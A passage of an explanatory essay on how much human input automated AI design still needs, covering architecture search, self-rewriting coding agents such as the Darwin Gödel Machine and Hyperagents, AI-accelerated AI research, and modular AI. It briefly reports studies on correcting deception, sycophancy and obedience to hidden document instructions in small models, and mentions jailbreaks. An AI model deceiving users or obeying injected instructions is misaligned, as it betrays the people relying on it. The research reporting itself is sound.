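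Chollet recommends comparing systems only on tasks that both can do, so his measure leaves out the tickets. On apples and gas meters, the collection already contains the whole solution, so its priors are 1, its generalisation difficulty is 0, and it scores 0 / 1 = 0. Suppose the designer has priors of 0.3, experience of 0.9 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 on each job. It scores 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5 and beats the collection.

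The first ranking depends on how long the jobs last. With seven-day jobs, the designer misses only a seventh of the reward, and both totals are 0.75. With longer jobs, the designer has the higher total. The second ranking stays the same however long the jobs last, even if they are too short for the designer to finish a program and earn anything.

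## How much of the work people still do in automated AI design

By Chollet's measure, an AI designer deserves little credit for a product if the designer's developers supplied most of the solution. With existing AI designers, people have usually chosen the search space, set the goal and written the tests used to select designs. If a designer handles new tasks only because people redo this work each time, much of its apparent generality comes from those people.

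### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used one neural network to design others. This network, the controller, describes each new network one setting at a time. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across a picture) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. A computer then builds and trains the new network, whose accuracy on pictures held back from training determines the controller's reward. Over time, the controller becomes more likely to describe networks that do well.

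The controller tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), Zoph and Le's experiments used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network that people had designed and 3.46% for another human design. The controller's own design had an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer.

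They also had a controller design a cell, a small unit that a network applies over and over as it reads a text. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 at predicting the next word, compared with 66.0 for the previous best. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, so lower is better.) The cell also set a record at predicting single characters and slightly improved a translation system that engineers had tuned for a different cell. The controller was harder to apply to a new task, because Zoph and Le had to define a new search space for the cells and train the controller again.

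The controller tested at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, or one in four trillion. Finding an excellent design in even so small a sample would be easy if good designs were common.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found evidence that in some search spaces, random search can do about as well as a leading search method. They picked designs at random from the search spaces of a method called DARTS and stopped training the unpromising ones early. This gave an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 56.4 on the text benchmark, compared with published results of 2.89% and 56.3 for ENAS, an earlier leading method. DARTS itself still did better. When all the random designs shared one set of weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed to test each one, random search roughly matched DARTS on images and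 set a new record for automated search on text.

Zoph and Le had used different search spaces, in which their controller beat random search. Comparisons in this field were also unreliable. Li and Talwalkar couldn't have exactly reproduced any of the 12 recent papers they examined. Still, their result suggests that people had filled the later search spaces with so many good designs that a program's method of choosing among them hardly mattered.

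### Starting from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove the human designer. Their search space contains whole learning programs made from 65 mathematical operations. Nearly all of these are taught by the end of high school, and none is specific to machine learning. Each program has three parts, which prepare its memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer.

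The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks a few programs at random, copies the best one and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. The new program then replaces the oldest one in the population.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for the simple task of fitting a linear relationship to data, Real and colleagues found only one acceptable program in 10 million random ones, and for other easy tasks the figure could be one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search at the linear task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder. The search method contributed a lot to the results here, unlike in the spaces that Li and Talwalkar studied.

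In one experiment by Real and colleagues, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each weight. They had limited the operations to ones such a network needs, which was a considerable hint. In a search with the full list of operations, the programs had to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures. The best evolved program got 84.1% right, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network that people had designed. It also did better on three other sets of pictures, including photographs of house numbers, where it scored 88.1% against 85.1%. But these two-layer networks are modest baselines. The best image networks of the time relied on convolution, the sliding of filters across a picture, which the search space couldn't express.

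Evolution produced different methods for different problems, which is the more interesting result for an on-request designer. Real and colleagues started it from a working network and gave it only 80 training examples. In 8 of 30 runs, it added random noise inside the network, a known way to stop a network from memorising its examples. It never did this in 30 runs with 800 examples. When training time was short, evolution produced methods that shrank the learning rate during training in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time.

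People still chose the three-part structure, the tasks and the score, and they had to help adapt the programs to new tasks. An evolved program might calculate its learning rate with an expression that happened to give a good value for the training tasks but a bad one for other tasks. A researcher then had to find that line of code and replace it with a tunable number.

### A learning rule for games

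In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, such as points in a game, and a learning rule determines how each experience changes it. Researchers had nearly always written these rules themselves. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) describes a rule that a machine found. The Google DeepMind team had a population of agents learn in many complex environments, and used the agents' combined experience to improve the rule they all learned by.

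The resulting rule beat every existing rule on a standard set of Atari games. The online summary *Paper Notes* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on benchmarks that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack, and a version discovered in a wider range of environments performed even better. An earlier rule, from Oh and colleagues' *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), was discovered using only toy environments but still worked fairly well on Atari games.

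The rule transfers much more widely than a slightly better image network does, because it is itself a way of learning. An agent that uses the rule still has to train on each new game, but nobody has to redesign the rule first. The process that found the rule is narrower, since it can design only learning rules. People also chose the environments, each of which came with a reward. If greater variety made the later version better, then some of the rule's generality comes from the people who collected the games.

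### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Large language models let automated designers work directly on ordinary programs. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes instead of proving them useful. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, is one of its creators. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent studies records of its own failures and produces a new agent by changing its own code, but not the underlying language model. An archive keeps every working agent, and any of them can become the parent of the next one.

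*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made sensible changes to their tools, such as viewing only the relevant lines of a file, or writing several solutions and choosing the best. The details of a change mattered a great deal, since two agents both added more precise editing, but one then scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

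The improvements partly carried over between the two benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only slightly, from 20% to 24.5%.

The published comparisons also show what the human-designed parts contributed. The full system scored 50% on SWE-bench. It scored 39% when only the first agent was allowed to make changes, so letting improved agents do the improving helped, but it scored only 23% without the archive. People had designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system couldn't change either.

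People had also written the instructions that tell an agent how to look for improvements, which were about coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on designing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. It typically scored 0 on both. After the researchers rewrote its instructions for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348 respectively. Nearly all of its ability on these two tasks therefore depended on a few paragraphs written by people.

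### How Hyperagents works

Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that wouldn't need those paragraphs. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The meta agent can rewrite itself as well. The loop runs as follows:

1. The researchers supply a very simple hyperagent. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model, and its meta agent has little more to go on than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system tests this hyperagent and puts it in an archive.
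2. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring hyperagents that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent's meta agent looks at earlier programs and their results and writes a changed copy of the whole hyperagent.
4. The system tests the new hyperagent on a few tasks, and on the rest only if it does well enough.
5. If the new program runs, it joins the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.
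6. After 80 to 200 rounds, the researchers take the hyperagent that did best in these tests and try it on tasks that the system has never seen.

The rule in step 2 gives each hyperagent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

In this formula, a is the hyperagent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working offspring the hyperagent has produced. Suppose m is 0.6. A hyperagent that scores 0.7 and has four offspring gets a weight of about 0.15, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets about 0.27. The weaker one is nearly twice as likely to become a parent, which keeps the search from building only on the current leader.

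On unseen papers, the typical score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing AI reviewer. On reward design, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The training task was to make a four-legged robot walk, and the final test was to get its body as high as possible, which works best if it jumps. Both scores were higher than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions, but the differences could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that hyperagents did about as well as that system without people tailoring the method to each job.

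#### Transfer to a new field

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving things in general. Hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards had to build a grader for solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 attempts. The score is the increase in the share of solutions that the grader graded the same as human experts did.

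| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something useful about designing agents. They had added to their code a record of how each version scored and a memory for conclusions and plans, which suggests what they had learned. In one note, an agent wrote that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and proposed a correction. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain in the equivalent test, even with rewritten instructions.

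The size of the gain is somewhat misleading, however. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format. There are only four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would be correct about a quarter of the time. Some of the 0.63 therefore reflects learning to use that format.

The head start also mostly disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that could be due to chance. A human-designed grader scored 0.670. A hyperagent that started from that grader reached 0.700 and raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

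### Why being able to write any program isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues point out that Python is Turing-complete, meaning that a Python program with enough time and memory can compute anything a computer can. Since a hyperagent can edit any of its code, they say it "has the potential to build any computable machine". If that meant it could design an AI for any task, it would be like the designer in the Go example, which designs AIs on request.

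Hyperagents can reach any program, but so can universal search, which is far too slow to be useful. A hyperagent run tests only one or two hundred programs, so its success depends on whether a good one is among them.

In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues made the first meta agent write every change. This version and the full system could both produce any Python program and differed only in how well they found good ones. The typical score on paper review was 0 for this version and 0.710 for the full system.

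A search also needs a way to measure its progress. A hyperagent can compare its paper reviewers because people have recorded which papers the conferences accepted. If a computable task has no score, the loop has no basis for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems like Hyperagents as "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues say that their results come from fixed tasks, a fixed language model and fixed tests, and do not establish unlimited improvement.

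### What people still supply

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the aim of this research as agents that improve from experience with minimal or no human input. The survey also shows that this has been difficult since the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Automatic tests now do that job thousands of times without a person watching, but people write most of the tests.

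Li and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine "human-seeded". They say people supplied the first agent and its tools, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmarks, the testing procedure and the safety restrictions. The AI read the records, thought of changes, wrote the code and produced the later agents. This description is fair, but it counts the language model only as part of the first agent, and the model may be the largest contribution.

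The table compares the systems on this point.

| System | What it can change | What scores the results | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | A few settings for each layer or cell | Labelled pictures or ordinary text | Kinds of layer that people invented |
| AutoML-Zero | A learning program in three parts | Labelled pictures | 65 mathematical operations |
| Oh and colleagues' method | A learning rule | Rewards in games | The general set-up of reinforcement learning |
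| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | A coding agent's tools and working methods | Programming tests | A trained language model |
| Hyperagents | Its whole program, including the part that makes changes | Benchmarks in four fields | A trained language model |

The search space in the second column grows much wider from top to bottom, but the last two systems can search such a wide space only because of what is in the last column. AutoML-Zero had no built-in knowledge of machine learning and had to run through thousands of programs a second. A hyperagent needs to try only a hundred because its language model has already learned what sensible code looks like. Ren and colleagues say that language models drastically reduce the search for workable changes. The models learned to do so largely from text and code that people wrote. People no longer list the options, but a great deal of their knowledge still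 reaches the designer through the model's training.

### Later attempts to need less from people

Two studies from the summer of 2026 test how much of the remaining human work is unnecessary when AIs design other AIs. Both concern scaffolding, which researchers now often call a harness.

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tracks an agent's recurring faults, the fixes it has tried for each, and whether they worked. With ten rounds of improvement, it averaged 78.4 on five benchmarks ranging from customer service to science experiments, compared with 62.6 for Hyperagents. A hand-designed agent beat Hyperagents on two of the five benchmarks but lost to ADIAS on all of them.

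ADIAS reduces the work people do for each new task, since the same method built good agents for five very different ones. It doesn't show that people can leave the method of improvement to the AI, because people designed the list of faults and the procedure for using it, and the system can't rewrite them. Hyperagents can invent something similar. It apparently didn't invent anything as good in ten rounds, though it might with more time. ADIAS also still relies on what people have published. It begins by looking up public information about each task, and without that step its score on a crafting game fell from 91 to 61.

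Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did for scaffolding roughly what Li and Talwalkar had done for network design. They compared a system that redesigns its scaffolding with the much simpler method of letting a model try each task five times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, the results averaged over three models were:

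| Method | Without tests to learn from | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffolding, one try | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five tries, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Redesigned scaffolding, one try | 67.4% | 69.7% |

In the first column, the model had to judge which of its own answers was best, and its choices raised the score by four points. But when it redesigned the scaffolding using its own judgment, the results got slightly worse. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave the redesigner tests for 45 of the tasks and tried its best scaffolding on 34 new ones, where it averaged 63.2%, the same as the original. On this benchmark, the AI designer needed tests from people to improve the scaffolding, and the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks.

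The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with fixed scaffolding and 77.5 when it could rewrite the scaffolding as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2, and in one game the tools it wrote raised its score from 11.8 to 100. Nobody told the models the aim, which reduced the human contribution in a way that the earlier systems didn't. However, the games still gave constant feedback, the models started with scaffolding that experts had carefully built, and each tool was for a single game.

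Zhang and colleagues report early signs that hyperagents can also improve the rule for choosing parents, which was fixed in their main experiments. If further experiments confirm this, people will have one fewer part to design.

### Whether human learners are any different

People also learn with a lot of help. Children don't choose their school subjects, write their own textbooks or mark their own exams, but we still consider their intelligence their own. Ren and colleagues mention that Alan Turing suggested building a "child machine" and training it with rewards and punishments. It would be unfair to require an AI designer to work without human help, since no person has ever done so. As Zhang and colleagues say, every real system has some part it can't change, and people can't redesign their brains or decide what causes them pain.

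Human help doesn't necessarily disqualify a machine. This is clearest for goals. An on-request designer is supposed to take its goals from customers, as an architect does, so being told what to build doesn't count against it. Using knowledge from human writing is similar, since human engineers also learn from books.

The reply is weaker for search spaces. A pupil can use a lesson beyond the exercise the teacher set, but Zoph and Le's controller could never produce a design outside its list, and people had to write a new list for each new kind of task. Systems that edit ordinary code largely avoid this limit.

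It is weakest for tests. After school, most adults work on tasks that come without a mark scheme. A cook judges the soup by tasting it. An engineer who has built something new has to work out how to tell whether it is any good, and sometimes notices that the official test measures the wrong thing. The AI designers in this section mostly improved by using scores that people or games provided, and the redesigner on Terminal-Bench made no progress without them. Hyperagents invented a way to track scores, but did not invent the scores themselves.

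A designer that could build an AI for any task would often have to make its own tests. For example, the natural history museum has 400,000 beetle labels and no answer key. Someone has to decide which labels to check by hand, whether an old place name counts as an error, and how many wrong dates are too many. An expert at the museum could make these decisions, but the designer would then need an expert for every task. To make them alone, it would have to know something about beetles, handwriting and what museums use their records for.

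## Whether designing AI requires broad understanding

A designer that accepts any request and has no experts to help it would presumably need to know as much about almost every field as the museum's designer needs to know about beetles. Its ability to design an AI for any task would then be evidence of broad understanding, whether or not building a skill into an AI counts as having that skill.

### What a request involves

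Drexler lists eight tasks for AI systems that develop other AI systems. The table applies them to an invented request from a care home that wants an AI to raise the alarm when a resident falls.

| Development task | What it could involve at the care home |
|---|---|
| Modelling human concerns | Realising that residents want help after a fall but no camera in the bathroom |
| Interpreting the request | Deciding whether sliding slowly off a chair is a fall |
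| Suggesting implementations | Proposing radar or floor sensors instead of video |
| Requesting clarification | Asking how many false alarms the night staff will put up with |
| Developing and testing the system | Including people who kneel to pray or look under the bed |
| Monitoring it in use | Noticing that a new carpet has changed the readings |
| Assessing feedback | Working out whether "it's useless" means too many alarms or late ones |
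| Upgrading and testing it again | Reducing false alarms without missing more falls |

An engineer who knew everything about neural networks but nothing about old age could get most of these wrong. Reading a book about care homes would help with this customer but not with the next, who might want to detect forged tickets. According to this argument, the designer needs the kind of general knowledge that people gain by living among others, because requests could be about any subject.

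Even if this is right, it shows only that the designer would understand many things, not that it could do them. It could know exactly why residents dislike cameras without being able to see, hear or help anyone up. It would get marks for general knowledge on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities, but none for vision or hearing.

Drexler doesn't think one system has to know all this, because different services can do the eight tasks. For example, he suggests training models on news, history, fiction, advice columns and law to predict what people approve of. A service that tunes the radar network could consult such a model without itself knowing anything about privacy. The development system as a whole still needs broad understanding. So the argument that designing AI requires broad understanding works if the designer is the whole system, but not if it is only the part that designs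 networks.

### Feedback instead of understanding

The case against the premise is that a designer needs to know only how to make systems learn, since the systems can learn the subject matter from data. AlphaZero's developers gave it only the rules of Go, and it learned which moves worked from the results of its games. Radiologists' labels can provide similar feedback for X-rays. The designer can try many networks and keep the one that agrees with the labels most often, without knowing any anatomy.

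This works only if the test measures the right thing. Suppose most X-rays of seriously ill patients came from a portable machine, because those patients couldn't walk to the X-ray room. A network meant to detect serious illness could get a high score by recognising the machine. A designer that knew how hospitals work might suspect this immediately. Without that knowledge, it could still discover the problem through the routine precaution of testing the network on another hospital's X-rays, but only if that hospital used its machines differently. Good general practice can replace some knowledge of a field, but probably not all of it.

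Current AI systems can do a lot when the tests are good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the model's scores on several benchmarks, and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret to check that the improvements were real.

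The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the secret benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person's idea got one attempt, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored methods. Keeping the best score favours the agents, because even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

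In another part of the study, the researchers gave some agents a human expert's idea to start from and let others choose their own direction, with 30 runs of each kind. The two groups did about equally well, so the experts' ideas added nothing the agents couldn't find themselves. But when the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the agents' score on agreeing with users fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. If that result holds up beyond the single run of each kind, knowledge of the field does help, and an agent can get it by reading.

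People had also put their own understanding into the tests, because they had to know what forms jailbreaks take. Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and the benchmarks for them covered three kinds: strange strings of characters, role-plays and rewordings. When agents could practise on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model as measured by an index of many benchmarks. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. So a designer can improve a system somewhat more capable than itself, at least in ways that an audit can measure.

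### How well AI does AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

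The rates also differ greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are ordinary parts of AI R&D, so an AI designer can evidently be good at one part of the job and poor at another, even when it is built on a model with very broad knowledge.

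The effect on a whole company may still be large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

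Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a doubling would require. In the earlier example, computing and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, and doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. In a simple model, the researchers' labour L and the computing C available for experiments matter equally:

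speed of progress in methods ∝ √(L × C)

Tripling the speed of research with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates a range of about four to nine after allowing for uncertainty. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about twelve.

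These estimates are rough. According to Lorica, the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

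Even if AI is speeding up research tenfold, it is doing so for people who work on AI, who know the subject, write their requests in its vocabulary and can tell a good result from a bad one. A care home manager can do none of this, so the speedup figures are weak evidence about how well an AI could design other AIs for care homes.

### Research judgment

AI researchers use the word "taste" for judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A designer with good taste needs fewer attempts to build something that works. Taste is the part of design most likely to draw on broad understanding, because there is no formula for choosing which idea to try next.

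Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the part that concerns experiments. They gave language models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing training data or predicting people's preferences. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI wrote all the code, so skill at programming hardly mattered. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems in the same way, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt at each became the standard. The main measure was:

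compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. So the best models already design experiments more efficiently than good human researchers, at least on small problems with a clear score.

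Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the problems, so the models had a description of the goal but no way to check their progress against it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts still had the score, which makes the comparison unfair to the models, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. But it is about what one would expect if the models had been relying partly on feedback in place of understanding.

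With no score to go by, the models made their own tests, much as the museum's designer would have to. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data was like and looked for similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data for testing, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Guessing what a customer's data will look like takes some knowledge of the customer's world, so this is modest evidence for the premise.

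Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality and found none with a wholly new component, but the human experts' solutions had none either. The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best of them measured how much scores varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

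Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, from August 2026, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it scores models against experts' preferences rather than how the research turned out, so a model that disagrees with the experts might sometimes be right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares AI research proposals with the research that people went on to publish. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the human papers came from 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Different approaches aren't necessarily worse, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals well below the human papers on their chances of success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did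 worst.

An on-request designer needs less of this judgment, since the customer chooses the problem. It still needs a concrete approach, which *IdeaTaste* found to be the models' weakest area. A designer with a fast, accurate test can make up for poor ideas by trying many of them, but that wouldn't work for the care home, which can't let the designer try 150 fall detectors on its residents.

### The expected gap between AI research and everything else

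The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats surpassing human AI researchers and surpassing experts in other fields as separate milestones. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, an AI better than any human AI researcher appears in September 2027, and one that surpasses people at practically everything follows within months. The research AI comes first because the company in the story concentrates on AI that can speed up the company's research. The more general AI follows quickly because the research AI does most of the remaining work.

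The group's later forecasting model puts superintelligence further away, with a median date of mid-2030, according to Jaffe and Sherburn. That date depends partly on how quickly research judgment improves. On *TasteVal*, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the forecasting model, the median moved to late 2028, and the probability that better judgment alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because their problems are small and easy to score.

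Cotra thinks METR's findings at Anthropic point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers expect, and that simply extending the acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. This reasoning depends heavily on progress at tasks with clear answers. If AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to score, AI research could advance rapidly, with a longer gap before AI matches the best teachers, diplomats or nurses.

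Any gap would mean that an AI can be a superb researcher without surpassing every expert. That refutes only an extreme version of the premise, because broad understanding requires much less than surpassing every expert. The AI researcher in these forecasts could still know as much about most subjects as an educated adult. A very short gap would also suggest that a good AI researcher can supply missing expertise quickly, as the Go designer does in a day.

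### Why current AI designers can't settle the matter

The AI designers in these studies are language models that were already trained on text about nearly every subject. Their breadth came from that training, so their success can't show that skill at design produces breadth. It also can't show that design requires breadth, because there is no narrow designer of similar strength to compare them with.

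A correlation between design skill and general ability doesn't show that designing AI requires broad understanding. On *TasteVal*, models that score higher on an index of general capability also have higher compute multipliers, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that research judgment may be improving as a by-product of general progress. But newer models have had more training of every kind, including in code and mathematics, and any of it could be responsible for the improvement. Earlier, narrower designers, such as Zoph and Le's controller, don't provide a useful comparison because they couldn't take requests.

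A useful test would compare designers that differ in breadth of understanding and as little else as possible. Researchers could train two language models of the same size with the same amount of computing. One would be trained on the usual mixture of text, and the other only on mathematics, code and AI research, plus enough ordinary language to follow a request. Both would then get identical training in AI design.

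Each designer would receive requests from fields that the narrow one had never read about, such as care homes, insects and contract law. Half the requests would come with an automatic test, and half with only a customer who could answer questions. Neither designer would be allowed to put an existing language model into its products, because the narrow one could then rely on that model's broad understanding. Chen and colleagues enforced a similar rule by having another AI read their agents' code. Experts in each field would judge the finished products without knowing which designer had made them.

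| How the narrow designer does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| As well as the broad one on all requests | A designer can learn what it needs from each request |
| As well only when there is an automatic test | Broad understanding matters mainly for deciding what counts as success |
| Worse on all requests | Broad understanding helps with design itself |

To find out whether learning to design AI produces breadth, the researchers would test the narrow model on unrelated subjects before and after its design training. A third model, initially identical to the narrow one, would get the same amount of extra training in something else, such as proving theorems. If only the design training improved the model's understanding of subjects like stories or everyday physics, that would be good evidence that learning to design AI also develops broader abilities.

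The experiment would be hard to do well. AI papers discuss X-rays, street scenes and birdsong, so a model that read only AI research would still learn a good deal about the world. A narrow model might also fail because it misread the requests, so the researchers would have to check that it understood them. They would also need many requests. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier, but the confidence interval ran from 19% to 104%. If other problems varied as much, narrowing the interval to roughly 35–70% would take about 24 problems.

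## How far specialised AIs can be combined

An AI designer without broad understanding could still belong to a composite system that handles every task, provided its members work well together. Drexler's collection of services and the patchwork AGI hypothesis both assume that they can. Richard Ngo, after talking with Drexler several times, questioned this assumption in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thinks builders face a trade-off, because it is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

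Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example is writing his essay on Drexler's ideas, which depended on his overall impression of them. He formed that impression through conversations and reading, and it kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass it to a service for writing essays. Ngo accepts that a general intelligence could have modules, as the brain has lobes. He objects to requiring that each module do a job that people have specified or can at least understand, because networks that learn their own internal divisions tend to outperform networks whose divisions people design.

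Even with a full set of good modules, someone or something has to combine them for each new task, and Ngo thinks this takes a broad understanding of the world. Suppose the organisers of a music festival ask how to keep the crowd safe in a heatwave. Services for forecasting weather, counting people in pictures, giving medical advice and planning bus routes are all relevant, the last because people will want to leave early, but none of them is designed to work out which services the task needs. Drexler's method matches a request to the closest service, but something would first have to divide this request into parts that individual services can handle.

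Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could itself consist of several limited services. They would then disagree about the factual question of whether such an overseer could keep up with a unified one.

### Fodor's routing problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related problem about human minds in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He argued against massive modularity, the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each evolved for a particular kind of problem. Fodor accepted that vision and some other abilities are modular, but denied that thinking in general is.

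Suppose a mind has one module for social bargains and another for physical objects. Something has to route each situation to the right module. A single mechanism that does this for both must process everything that either of them handles, so it is less specialised than they are. If each module has its own mechanism for selecting inputs, something has to route situations to those mechanisms, and the same problem arises. The senses can't do all the sorting. Eyes can detect that a thing is red, but no sight or sound is common to all bargains, and working out that two people have made a deal can take a lot of ordinary thinking.

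H. Clark Barrett, an anthropologist who defends modular theories, replied in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005) that a mind may not need a router. An enzyme in a cell bumps into many molecules but reacts only with those that fit its shape. Similarly, all the modules could have access to one pool of information, and each could start work when it met information of the right form.

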